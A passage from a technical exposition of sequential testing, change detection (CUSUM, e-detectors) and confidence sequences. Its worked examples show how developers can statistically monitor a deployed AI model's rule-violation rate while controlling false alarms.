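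Skovlund also applied both boundaries to a completed breast cancer trial of 350 patients, about half of whom received the drug tamoxifen. The trial had one analysis, after 10 years, but Skovlund supposed looks after 4, 7 and 10 years. After 4 years, 22 patients on tamoxifen and 34 in the control group had relapsed, a difference with a p-value of 0.0114. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. Pocock's limit for three looks is 0.022, so the trial would have stopped. O'Brien and Fleming's first limit is 0.0006, so the trial would have continued until year 7, when the p-value of 0.0001 was below the limit of 0.0151. Stopping at year 4 would have spared later patients the worse treatment, but the decision would have been based on only 56 relapses. Skovlund prefers O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for survival data, because survival curves that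 separate early sometimes cross later.

A simpler rule is to test at the 0.1% level at every interim look and at nearly 5% at the end. By the union bound, four interim looks add at most 0.4 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Skovlund suggests this rule for trials that turn out to need unplanned looks.

### Error spending

Both Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries require the analyst to choose the maximum number of looks beforehand, and their standard tables assume equal spacing. Committees do not always meet on schedule. Lan and DeMets replaced the fixed list of looks with a function that specifies how much of the false-alarm budget the trial may have used by each point. Let $t$ be the fraction of the planned data that has arrived, and let $\alpha(t)$ rise from 0 at $t=0$ to 5% at $t=1$. If the $k$-th look happens at fraction $t_k$, the analyst sets its threshold so that,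 under the null hypothesis,

$$P(\text{first crossing at look }k)=\alpha(t_k)-\alpha(t_{k-1}).$$

The simplest function is a straight line, which lets each of five equally spaced looks use 1%. At the first look the threshold is 2.58, as for any single test at 1%. If the analyst used 2.58 again at the second look, 1% of null trials would be beyond it, but nearly a quarter of those would already have crossed at the first look. Because those trials have already been counted as false alarms, the analyst can lower the second threshold to 2.49 and still use only 1%. The union bound would leave it at 2.58.

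The boundary in the last column of the table comes from a function that Lan and DeMets designed to resemble O'Brien and Fleming's plan,

$$\alpha(t)=4\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.24}{\sqrt t}\right)\right].$$

The function has released 0.08 percentage points of the budget by 40% of the data, 0.76 by 60%, and 2.4 by 80%. If the committee looks only twice, halfway and at the end, the same function gives thresholds of 2.96 and 1.97. The analyst can calculate each threshold when the look takes place, from the times of the looks so far. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* explains that this allows unplanned and unequally spaced looks.

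The analyst still has to fix the function and the total amount of data in advance, since $t$ is undefined without that total. The timing of the looks also must not depend on the results. If a committee meets again sooner because the last result was nearly significant, the false-positive rate differs from the one the calculation assumes.

For a monitor that reads responses, the maximum response length can serve as the planned total, but most responses end well before it. If a response ends at 40% of the maximum, the O'Brien-Fleming-like function has allowed less than a sixtieth of the budget, so the monitor has hardly any power on that response. A function that spends faster early on suits short responses better but makes later thresholds stricter. A deployment with no planned end has no planned total, so it needs methods without a fixed number of looks, which appeared from 1967 onwards.

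### Spending without known correlations

The thresholds in the table also depend on the joint distribution of $Z_n$ across looks. Statisticians know this distribution for sums of independent observations, but developers rarely know it for the scores of a learned classifier. In *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024) avoid the problem by dividing the budget with the union bound, which holds under any dependence. They recover some of the power this loses by requiring several crossings before the test stops.

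If the false-alarm probability is limited to 5% per run of 100 looks, requiring ten crossings instead of one raises the crossing probability allowed at each look from 0.05% to 0.5%. The expected number of crossings in a safe run is then at most 0.5, so by Markov's inequality the probability of ten or more is at most 5%. Isolated spikes in the score no longer trigger an alarm, but even an obvious failure raises no alarm until the tenth crossing. Bax and colleagues also prove that no constant significance requirement can work for an unlimited number of looks, though one that tightens very slowly can.

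### Should the stopping rule matter?

All these corrections assume that a result is weaker evidence if the analyst looked several times. Some statisticians rejected that assumption. For example, two teams might test the same model on the same 100 outputs and finish with $Z_{100}=2.0$. One team had planned a single test after 100 outputs. The other had tested after every output, intending to stop at the first significant result, which came at output 100. Both teams have the same data, so these statisticians argued that the evidence should not depend on what one team would have done if the data had been different.

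According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in the data depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. The stopping rule doesn't affect this evidence, because the decision to continue depends only on the data already seen. It therefore contributes the same factor to the probability under every hypothesis and cancels out of any likelihood ratio. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a long review of Armitage's book of that name, Anscombe (1963) argued that experimenters should follow this principle instead of calculating the error rates of a plan. He called sequential analysis "a hoax" and wanted experimenters to feel free to change their stopping rule halfway through.

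In his reply, Armitage doubted that researchers should turn vague prior beliefs into numbers, and he thought the trials Anscombe's theory required were too large for the available resources. He also expected overwhelming pressure to stop a trial once the treatments differed by three or four standard errors, even where Anscombe's theory recommended continuing.

The more basic reply is that the false-alarm rate is a property of the policy, and the two teams' policies differ. If the model is fine and both teams repeat their procedures many times on fresh data, the first team raises a false alarm in 5% of its experiments and the second in 37%. A developer who promises to interrupt at most 5% of harmless conversations is promising to limit this rate, so keeping the promise depends on the stopping rule. *Lucien Le Cam* (2013), a blog post from the error-statistics school, accepts repeated tests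 as long as the experimenter plans for them with a smaller significance level. The calculation may suit automatic monitors better than medical trials, because software can follow its stopping rule exactly. Armitage came to regard stopping boundaries as general guidance, because trial committees also weigh side effects and other trials.

Armitage had already debated the point with Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, in a discussion published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Armitage said that if an investigator deliberately stops once the data are far enough from a hypothesis, then "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He asked whether Bayesian methods were not equally vulnerable to an experimenter who keeps collecting data for long enough.

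Savage answered with the example of an urn that contains either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. The experimenter draws with replacement, hoping to make a case for mostly red. After $r$ red and $b$ black draws, the likelihood ratio is $3^{r-b}$, which first exceeds 10 when there have been three more red draws than black. If the urn is mostly black, the probability that this ever happens is 1 in 27, below the general limit of 1 in 10 given by Ville's inequality, although Savage did not use that name. A likelihood ratio against a single null distribution therefore satisfies both sides, because its meaning does not depend on the stopping rule and its false-alarm rate is bounded under every stopping rule.

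The agreement no longer holds when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. Savage considered an unknown mean with a broad prior distribution around zero, and an experimenter who samples until the odds in favour of a positive mean have risen tenfold. If the mean is negative, the experimenter's probability of success, averaged over the negative values and weighted by the prior, is at most 1 in 10. But as Savage acknowledged, success is almost certain if the mean is only very slightly negative. He did not think this a flaw, because someone with that prior considers such values very unlikely. For a developer, it can be a serious flaw. If a model's error rate stays permanently just below the permitted level, a monitor built this way will probably flag it eventually, and the 1-in-10 limit helps only if healthy deployments vary as the prior assumes.

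George Barnard, who had led Armitage's wartime group, took a position between the two. In 1952 he had told Savage that the stopping rule is irrelevant, an idea Savage at first thought scandalous. By the time of the discussion, Barnard applied that idea only to choices between fully specified hypotheses. He now held that the stopping rule does matter when the experimenter has only one hypothesis and wants to know whether the data agree with it. His example was someone who tests for extrasensory perception and vows to continue until the result reaches a significance level of one in ten thousand. Barnard would judge the result by how long it took, and would count it as very weak evidence if it took very long.

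## 1954–1986: detecting a change that may come late

Wald's test compares two explanations of a whole record: nothing is wrong, or something has been wrong since the first output. A deployed model often fits neither, because it may work properly for months and then fail after an update or after users find a new way to misuse it. Statisticians call the moment of failure a changepoint and the search for it change detection. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the field to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart's control charts were influential. Shewhart's rule judges each observation on its own. Methods that accumulate evidence about a late change appeared from the 1950s, after Wald's work.

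### What a long sound period costs

Take again the stream that violates a rule in 1% of outputs while all is well and in 5% after a failure, and the gambler whose wealth each output multiplies by 5 or by 0.95/0.99 (the likelihood ratio). While the model is sound, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

$$0.01\ln 5+0.99\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99}\approx-0.0247$$

per output. After the failure it changes by

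$$0.05\ln 5+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99}\approx+0.0413 .$$

Over 1,000 sound outputs the logarithm falls by about 24.7, which leaves a typical gambler with two hundred-billionths of a dollar. To reach 20 dollars, the gambler must first recover those 24.7 and then gain another $\ln 20\approx3.0$. That takes roughly

$$\frac{24.7+3.0}{0.0413}\approx 670$$

outputs, with about 34 violations among them. If the model had failed at the very first output, roughly 73 outputs would have been enough. The delay grows in proportion to the sound period, so a failure after 100,000 sound outputs would take about 60,000 outputs to detect.

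The delay is so long because the test martingale counts every clean output, however old, as evidence against a failure.

### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, which was to stop the evidence from sinking below its starting value. Write $L_t$ for the multiplier at look $t$, here 5 or 0.96. Page's statistic is

$$C_t=L_t\cdot\max\{C_{t-1},1\},\qquad C_0=0,$$

and the alarm sounds when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $c$. Page worked with logarithms, which turn the products into sums, so statisticians call the method the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. (Researchers have since applied it to agents' runs and to hallucinations in generated text.)

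Whenever the value drops below 1, the next bet starts again with a full dollar. The same recursion describes a game in which a new gambler with one dollar joins at every look and all the gamblers place the same bets from then on. $C_t$ is the wealth of the richest gambler at look $t$. If the failure began at look 1,001, the gambler who joined at that look carries no losses from the sound period, and $C_t$ can be computed without knowing which gambler that is.

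The earlier example had violations at outputs 12, 30 and 47, which brought the test martingale to 20.4. The CUSUM reaches 32 at output 47 because the eleven clean outputs at the start do not lower it.

The least favourable position at the start of a failure is the floor. From there, a CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 needs roughly

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.0413}\approx 220$$

outputs, whether the model was sound for 1,000 outputs or for 100,000. This figure and the 670 are approximations from the expected growth of the logarithm. They ignore the fact that the last violation usually carries the value past the threshold, and the CUSUM figure also ignores the losses that the floor cuts off after the failure. In this example those effects change each figure by less than 5%.

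A strict upper bound on the average delay comes from Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*. If the outputs after the failure are independent, with an expected logarithmic growth of $I$ and a variance of $V$ per output, the average delay is at most

$$\frac{\ln c}{I}+\frac{V}{I^2}+1 .$$

The three terms here are 223, 76 and 1, so the average delay cannot exceed 300 outputs.

### The average run length

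The threshold has to be much higher than 20 because the CUSUM keeps restarting with a new dollar. If a run continues forever and nothing goes wrong, one of these fresh starts is certain to reach any fixed threshold eventually, so no threshold can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5%. Page instead measured false alarms by the average run length, which is the expected number of looks before an alarm when nothing goes wrong.

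A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 looks. The proof uses the gamblers who join one by one. Their bets are fair, so on average their combined wealth equals the money they have brought in, which is one dollar per look. Suppose they all quit at the first look at which their combined wealth reaches 10,000 dollars. On average, they have then brought in at least 10,000 dollars, which takes at least 10,000 looks. The CUSUM equals the richest gambler's wealth, which never exceeds the combined wealth, so it cannot reach 10,000 any earlier.

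That last comparison is very loose. If the outputs are independent and violate the rule at exactly 1%, a direct calculation puts the CUSUM's average run length at roughly 700,000, seventy times the guaranteed 10,000. Lowering the threshold to about 145 would still give an average run length of 10,000 and would cut the delay from roughly 220 outputs to roughly 120. This lower threshold remains safe if the violation rate given the run so far is sometimes below 1%, because fewer violations can only lower the CUSUM. Developers seldom know the distribution of a learned classifier's scores well enough to make such a calculation.

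How likely is a false alarm within a given period? With independent outputs, each return to the floor is a fresh and independent attempt to reach the threshold, and each attempt has a tiny chance of success. The waiting time until the first success is then approximately exponential. If the average run length is 10,000 looks, the chance of a false alarm within 1,000 looks is about

$$1-e^{-1{,}000/10{,}000}\approx 9.5\% .$$

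With an average run length of 10,000 looks, the chance that a sound run has had a false alarm passes 5% after about 510 looks, and reaches 50% by look 6,900 and 63% by look 10,000. The average therefore doesn't guarantee 10,000 looks without a false alarm.

The approximation depends on the fresh starts being alike. The average run length alone gives almost no information about early false alarms. The sound model described earlier violates the rule only in the 20% of runs on certain topics, at a rate of 5%. The alarm never goes off in the other 80%, so the average run length is infinite. In the 20% it typically goes off after a couple of hundred outputs, so a fifth of all the model's runs end in an early false alarm.

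### Lorden's criterion and the optimality of CUSUM

Average run length needs a counterpart for detection delay. Page used the expected time to an alarm when the failure is present from the start. Gary Lorden proposed a stricter measure in 1971. Let $\nu$ be the number of sound outputs before the failure, $x_1,\dots,x_\nu$ those outputs, and $T$ the look at which the alarm sounds. Lorden's worst-case delay is

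$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ E_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+\mid x_1,\dots,x_\nu\big].$$

The expectation averages over what happens after the failure. The inner maximum takes the sound history that gives the longest expected delay (ignoring histories of probability zero), and the outer maximum takes the failure time that does the same. Lorden sought the monitor with the smallest worst-case delay among all those with an average run length of at least $\gamma$. A test martingale with a fixed bet has an infinite worst-case delay, because its delay keeps growing as the sound period gets longer. In 1985, Moshe Pollak introduced a less pessimistic criterion, which averages over the sound histories with no alarm and takes the worst case only over the changepoint.

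Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of a very long average run length. Its worst-case delay is then approximately

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I},$$

and to first order no other monitor does better. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$, false alarms are cheap to reduce. In the example, making them ten times rarer costs about 56 more outputs of delay.

In 1986, George Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every average run length, not only in the limit, according to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022). Ritov gave a second proof in 1990, based on a different formulation of the change time, according to *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008).

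The theorem requires independent observations, known distributions before and after the failure, and a threshold that gives exactly the required average run length, which is about 145 in the example. A developer may not meet these conditions. A CUSUM with the universal threshold of 10,000 is optimal for an average run length of 700,000, which is not the length the developer required.

### Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5%

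A developer may still want the older guarantee that a sound run has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. Shin and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds if the gamblers share a single dollar instead of bringing one each. For example, the gambler who joins at look $t$ may receive $1/(t(t+1))$ dollars. These shares add up to one dollar over an endless run, so the combined wealth is again a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars in a sound run, so the monitor can raise an alarm at that level.

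The drawback is that the detection delay grows with the age of the deployment. The gambler who joins at look 1,001 starts with about a millionth of a dollar and has to multiply it by about 20 million. The table gives approximate delays, calculated from the expected logarithmic growth, for runs with no earlier false alarm.

| Sound outputs before the failure | One test martingale, alarm at 20 | One dollar shared among gamblers, alarm at 20 | CUSUM, alarm at 10,000 |
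|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 90 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 670 | 410 | 220 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 630 | 220 |
| Guarantee for sound runs | at most 5% ever alarm | at most 5% ever alarm | average run length of at least 10,000 |

Sharing the dollar detects a failure about 20 outputs later if it is there from the start, but more than 59,000 outputs sooner if it begins after 100,000 outputs. For a long deployment, it is clearly the better of the two ways to keep the chance of a false alarm within 5%.

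Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, reach a similar compromise by raising the CUSUM's threshold over time. Their threshold at look $n$, for a total false-alarm probability of $a$, is

$$\frac{\zeta(r)\,n^r}{a},\qquad r>1,\qquad \zeta(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} i^{-r}.$$

For independent outputs from a sound model, the chance that the CUSUM is at or above $c$ at any given look is at most $1/c$. This follows from Ville's inequality applied to the outputs in reverse order. These bounds add up to $a$ across all looks, so by a union bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $a$. With $r=2$ and $a=5\%$, a failure that begins after 1,000 sound outputs takes roughly 440 outputs to detect, close to the 410 in the table.

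Huang and Veeravalli prove that no monitor can avoid the growing delay. They measure latency, the delay that a monitor exceeds with at most a chosen small probability, no matter when the failure begins. If the chance of a false alarm over a horizon of $N$ looks must stay below a fixed level, the latency of every monitor grows at least in proportion to $\ln N$. A monitor can have a delay that does not depend on the age of the deployment, or a fixed bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but not both.

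### E-detectors

Classical CUSUM needs the likelihood ratio of two known distributions. Shin and colleagues keep the argument with the gamblers and drop most of that requirement. They define an e-detector as a non-negative process $M$ that satisfies

$$E[M_\tau]\le E[\tau]$$

for every stopping rule $\tau$ and every distribution that counts as sound. In the gamblers' terms, the expected wealth never exceeds the money paid in. An alarm at $M_t\ge 1/a$ then has an average run length of at least $1/a$, by the same reasoning as before and for any sample size.

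To build an e-detector, the developer starts a new e-process at every look. An e-process is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis at every stopping time. Likelihood ratios and other test martingales are examples, but e-processes also exist for null hypotheses that contain many distributions. The developer can then follow either the largest of them, as in CUSUM, or their sum, which generalises a method by Shiryaev and Roberts. For the simplest kind of e-process, the sum has the recursion

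$$S_t=L_t\,(S_{t-1}+1),\qquad S_0=0 .$$

Shin and colleagues recommend the sum if $1/a$ is the only threshold that the developer can justify. At the same threshold, the sum has the same guarantee as the maximum and always raises the alarm at least as early. In the example, with independent outputs at exactly 1% and a threshold of 10,000, the average run length is about 17,000 for the sum and 700,000 for the maximum, so the maximum is far more conservative than the guarantee requires.

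Outputs before the failure no longer have to be independent or identically distributed. For yes-or-no outputs, the chance of a violation given everything so far must be at most 1%, which is the same condition that a single test martingale needs. For scores between 0 and 1, the conditional mean only has to stay below a stated limit, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The developer also no longer has to guess the failure rate correctly, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The developer could split each new dollar equally among bets on 2%, 5% and 10%. If the true rate is 5%, the 5% bet starts with a third of a dollar, which delays the alarm by at most about 27 outputs by the same approximation. Shin and colleagues give a method for choosing the bets and their weights, and bound the resulting delay when outputs after the change are independent.

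Their worked example uses the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. The null hypothesis is that the team's chance of winning, given its record so far, is at most 49%, and the bets cover improved win rates from 51% to 90%. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, the alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The data contain only one such change, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

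In a simulation in the same paper, the rate changes from 50% to 60%, and the target average run length is 500. CUSUM, given both rates and an exact threshold, had a worst average delay of 91 observations. A common alternative that estimates the new rate from the data, also given an exact threshold, had a worst average delay of 124. The summed e-detector was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and used the universal threshold of 500. It performed well overall and detected late changes even faster than the fully informed CUSUM. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which concerns only the worst changepoint.

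### Fixed windows

A hospital or a company may find "one false alarm per 10,000 looks on average" hard to plan around and prefer a limit for each week or month. Huang and Veeravalli note that Tze Leung Lai had already considered limiting false alarms within a window in 1998, although the window's length depended on the chosen false-alarm level. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* lets the user choose both the length and the level, for example 30 days and 10%. The monitor from the topic example would not meet such a limit, because a fifth of its runs had early false alarms even though its average run length was infinite.

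The analyst sets the threshold by simulation. They generate many sound data streams, each with a run-in period and one window, and run the daily test on all of them. They record the most suspicious result in each window and choose a threshold that only 10% of these results cross. This accounts for the overlap between successive tests, because the simulated tests overlap in the same way.

In simulations with windows of 7 and 14 days, the method came close to its targets of 10% and 20%. Testing at 5% every day without a correction produced too many false alarms, particularly over 14 days. Dividing the budget equally among the days tended to produce too few false alarms and missed more real changes. The control is only approximate because it depends on a realistic simulation of sound data and on a finite number of simulated streams. The calibration covers only the first window after the run-in,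 but its threshold could plausibly carry over to later windows, since it hardly changed when the run-in grew from 30 to 100 days.

A limit on the chance of a false alarm in each window also allows false alarms to accumulate. An application to smartphone movement data from adolescents and young adults with unstable moods set this limit at 20% per 7-day window. If weeks are roughly independent, that is about one false alarm every five weeks for each person monitored.

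Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, apply a window to detection instead. They still control false alarms through the average run length, but an alarm counts as a success only if it sounds within the first $w$ observations after a failure begins. This suits a failure that does all its damage quickly, or one that comes and goes. If $w=1$, the best rule is Shewhart's, which uses only the current observation. For longer windows, the rule that performs best on average adds up the evidence for every possible starting point within the last $w$ observations and compares the sum with a boundary that depends on the recent data.

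A constant boundary is nearly optimal in the worst case once the window is long compared with $\ln\gamma/I$, Lorden's approximate delay. That delay is about 220 outputs for the example stream with an average run length of 10,000. A developer who must catch the failure within 50 outputs has far too short a window for this result to apply, and would see only two or three violations in it on average at a 5% violation rate. The exact results again require independent observations and known distributions, and Tajer and Heydari warn that the guarantees generally fail if a developer simply substitutes estimated distributions.

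## 1967–2024: confidence sequences and e-processes

An alarm shows that a model's violation rate is too high, but not how high. An operator who has found 10 violations in 1,000 outputs usually wants an estimate of the rate with a margin of error. The standard tool is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

The 95% coverage of a confidence interval applies to one sample size, fixed in advance. For a normal mean, the interval misses the true value exactly when a 5% significance test would wrongly reject that value. Armitage's 37% chance of a false rejection over 100 looks is therefore also the chance that at least one of 100 successive intervals misses the true value.

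In 1967, Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins replaced the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$ that all contain the true value $\theta$ at once with a stated probability:

$$P(\theta\in C_n\text{ for every }n\ge 1)\ge 1-a .$$

For a 95% confidence sequence, $a$ is 5%. A monitor can raise an alarm once the whole interval lies above the permitted violation rate, and an operator can give the all-clear once it lies below. The chance of ever raising a false alarm or giving a false all-clear is at most 5%. Wald's 1947 book already contains sequences of this kind.

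*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) proves that the guarantee also holds at a check chosen afterwards. Suppose an auditor reads a finished log and quotes its most alarming interval. That interval can miss the true value only if at least one interval in the log does, which happens in at most 5% of logs.

### Dividing the error among sample sizes

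The simplest construction combines the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent observations between 0 and 1 with the same mean. At a fixed sample size $n$, Hoeffding's interval is the sample mean plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/a)}{2n}} .$$

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns this into a confidence sequence by allowing an error of only $6a/(\pi^2n^2)$ at sample size $n$. Because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, these allowances add up to $a$. The half-width becomes

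$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(\pi^2n^2/(3a)\big)}{2n}} .$$

At $n=1{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the confidence sequence has a half-width of 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the fixed-sample interval. The sequence needs about 5,800 observations to reach 0.043.

Much of this widening is avoidable. The interval at look 1,000 is allotted less than a millionth of the total error probability, although it is almost the same as the interval at look 999 and so adds hardly any new risk of error.

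### From a single bet to a mixture

Hoeffding's inequality itself comes from a bet. If an observation $X$ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $\mu$, then

$$e^{\lambda(X-\mu)-\lambda^2/8}$$

has an expected value of at most 1 for every number $\lambda$. A gambler who multiplies a dollar by this factor at each look therefore holds a test supermartingale, provided that the mean given the past is always $\mu$. A positive $\lambda$ is a bet that the true mean is higher than $\mu$, and a negative $\lambda$ is a bet that it is lower. By Ville's inequality, each gambler has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40 dollars. The analyst excludes every $\mu$ against which one of the two has become that rich. What remains is the sample mean plus or minus

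$$\frac{\ln(2/a)}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda}{8},$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the size of both bets.

With $\lambda=0.172$, the half-width at $n=1{,}000$ is 0.043, the same as that of Hoeffding's fixed-sample interval. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) point out this match in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. The analyst can therefore look at any time and still match the width of Hoeffding's interval at one sample size of their choice, but the interval is wider than Hoeffding's at all other sample sizes. In particular, its half-width never falls below $\lambda/8$, about 0.021, however many observations arrive.

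The method of mixtures removes this floor. Instead of betting with one $\lambda$, the gambler splits the dollar among many values. A large $\lambda$ pays off early if the true mean is far from $\mu$, while a small one pays off late and can detect small differences. The total is still a test supermartingale, because an average of fair bets is fair. If the gambler divides the dollar according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\rho$, the total wealth after $n$ looks is

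$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{v+\rho}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{S^2}{2(v+\rho)}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the differences $X_i-\mu$, and $v=n/4$ for observations between 0 and 1. Setting this equal to $1/a$ and solving for $S/n$ gives the half-width

$$\frac1n\sqrt{(v+\rho)\,\ln\frac{v+\rho}{a^2\rho}} .$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to a fixed-sample interval. With $\rho\approx30$, that sample size is $n=1{,}000$, where the half-width is 0.048.

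For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, $v$ equals $n$, and the mixture gives a threshold that changes with $n$ for $|Z_n|$, the test statistic from repeated significance tests. Howard and colleagues put this threshold at about 3.0 at the chosen sample size and 3.6 at a hundred times that size, so a poor guess at the sample size does little harm. A single planned test uses 1.96, and Pocock's boundary for five looks uses 2.41. The rising threshold solves the problem that Robbins described in 1952, because the test has at least a 95% probability of never rejecting a true null hypothesis. Statisticians call it a test of power one because it is certain to reject a false null hypothesis eventually.

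### Stitching over epochs

Howard and colleagues also improve the union bound. They divide time into epochs, each twice as long as the one before (for example, looks 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on), and divide the error budget among epochs instead of looks. Within each epoch they use a single bet, with $\lambda$ chosen for the middle of the epoch. They then fit a smooth curve above all the resulting bounds, and call the whole construction stitching.

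Look 1,000 falls in the tenth epoch. In one of their examples, that epoch receives about 1.3% of the budget, and the single bet covers all 512 looks in it. For observations between 0 and 1, the half-width is

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n)+0.72\ln(10.4/a)}{n}} ,$$

or 0.065 at $n=1{,}000$. The table compares the half-widths of the constructions at 95% confidence.

| Observations | Fixed sample (Hoeffding) | Error divided among looks | Single bet for $n=1{,}000$ | Stitching | Normal mixture for $n=1{,}000$ |
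|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.259 | 0.236 | 0.200 | 0.191 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.095 | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0336 | 0.0236 | 0.0211 | 0.0162 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0215 | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |

A fixed-sample interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The stitched interval shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, the fastest that the law of the iterated logarithm allows over an endless run. The normal mixture shrinks slightly more slowly, at $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, but is narrower in every row of the table. Howard and colleagues recommend mixtures for most practical work because experiments rarely run beyond a hundred times their earliest possible stopping time. They also prove that no one can tighten an exact mixture boundary of this kind at every sample size without exceeding the error budget, so an analyst can only choose the sample sizes at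 which it should be tight.

### Betting against every possible mean

Hoeffding's bets allow for the largest possible variance of an observation between 0 and 1, which is 1/4. A stream with 1% violations has a variance of only about 0.01, so these intervals are much wider than necessary.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set up a separate game for every candidate mean $m$ between 0 and 1. The wealth in game $m$ after $n$ observations is

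$$K_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)\big),$$

where the gambler must choose $\lambda_i$ before seeing $X_i$ and keep it small enough to avoid debt. If the true mean is $m$, every factor has an expected value of exactly 1. If it is not, a good gambler makes money. The confidence set consists of all $m$ for which the wealth is still below $1/a$. There are infinitely many games, but the set misses the true mean only if the gambler gets rich in the one game that is fair. The analyst therefore doesn't have to divide the error budget among the candidates.

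The choice of $\lambda_i$ affects only the width of the interval. In an example for yes-or-no data that goes back to Ville, the gambler predicts each output from the record so far. After $k$ violations in $i$ outputs, the gambler puts the probability that the next output is a violation at $(k+1)/(i+2)$ and bets against $m$ accordingly. With 10 violations in 1,000 outputs, the 95% intervals are as follows.

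| Method | Interval for the violation rate | Valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial interval | 0.5% to 1.8% | no |
| Betting with Ville's predictions | 0.2% to 2.8% | yes |
| Stitching with estimated variance | 0% to 3.9% | yes |
| Normal mixture for $n=1{,}000$ | 0% to 5.8% | yes |

The third row uses an empirical Bernstein bound from Howard and colleagues. It replaces the worst-case variance with the squared errors of predictions made before each observation. The bound is valid for any such predictions, and more accurate ones make it narrower.

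With Ville's predictions, the operator can give the all-clear at a 1% limit after 984 clean outputs in a row, when the interval drops below 1%. A single planned test at the 5% level needs only 299. A gambler who stakes everything on there being no violations would also need 299, but would lose everything at the first violation.

Asiaee's experiments check explanations of how a neural network works inside. An evaluator alters the network's internal state, scores from 0 to 1 how far its behaviour departs from what the explanation predicts, and stops once the upper bound on the average score is low enough. Betting-based confidence sequences reduced the resources needed to reach a conclusion by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with Hoeffding-type sequences.

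The betting sequences assume a constant mean, but empirical Bernstein sequences can track the average of the conditional means up to the current look even when the mean changes. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give a newer formula for bounding that average. They report that it is the tightest explicit formula they found for changing means, at sample sizes of up to about a million. But when a failure follows a long sound period, the average is slow to reflect it, so that case still calls for change detection.

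### Exact and asymptotic guarantees

All these sequences are exact, which means that the guarantee holds from the first observation as long as the stated assumptions do. An asymptotic confidence sequence relies on a normal approximation instead. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, define it through a starting point $m$, the first look at which the analyst uses the intervals. Coverage must approach the stated level as the starting point moves later:

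$$\liminf_{m\to\infty}P(\theta\in C_n\text{ for every }n\ge m)\ge 1-a .$$

Asymptotic confidence sequences are narrower and can handle observations without a known upper limit. But the definition sets no minimum sample size for the first look, and for rare events that minimum may be very large. At a violation rate of 1%, 100 outputs typically contain about one violation, which is far too few for a normal approximation.

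Howard and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations of 100,000 observations each. One strategy used the normal mixture with the estimated variance in place of the true variance. It kept the error rate within 5% for events with a 50% chance, but its intervals were too narrow for events with a 1% chance, and the error rate exceeded 5%. The empirical Bernstein sequence kept the error rate within 5% and was only slightly wider in large samples.

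### E-processes and always-valid p-values

A null hypothesis such as "the violation rate is at most 1%" contains many distributions, and statisticians call it composite. A likelihood ratio compares the data with only one distribution, so it cannot test a composite hypothesis directly. An e-process $E_n$, the building block of e-detectors, can. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, state its defining condition as

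$$E_P[E_\tau]\le 1$$

for every distribution $P$ in the null hypothesis and every stopping rule $\tau$. The false-alarm bound for an alarm at $1/a$ therefore holds whichever of these distributions is the true one.

One way to build an e-process is to run a separate game against every distribution in the null hypothesis and report the smallest wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, one of these games is fair, and the smallest wealth cannot exceed the wealth in that game. When all the gamblers use the same predictions, this gives

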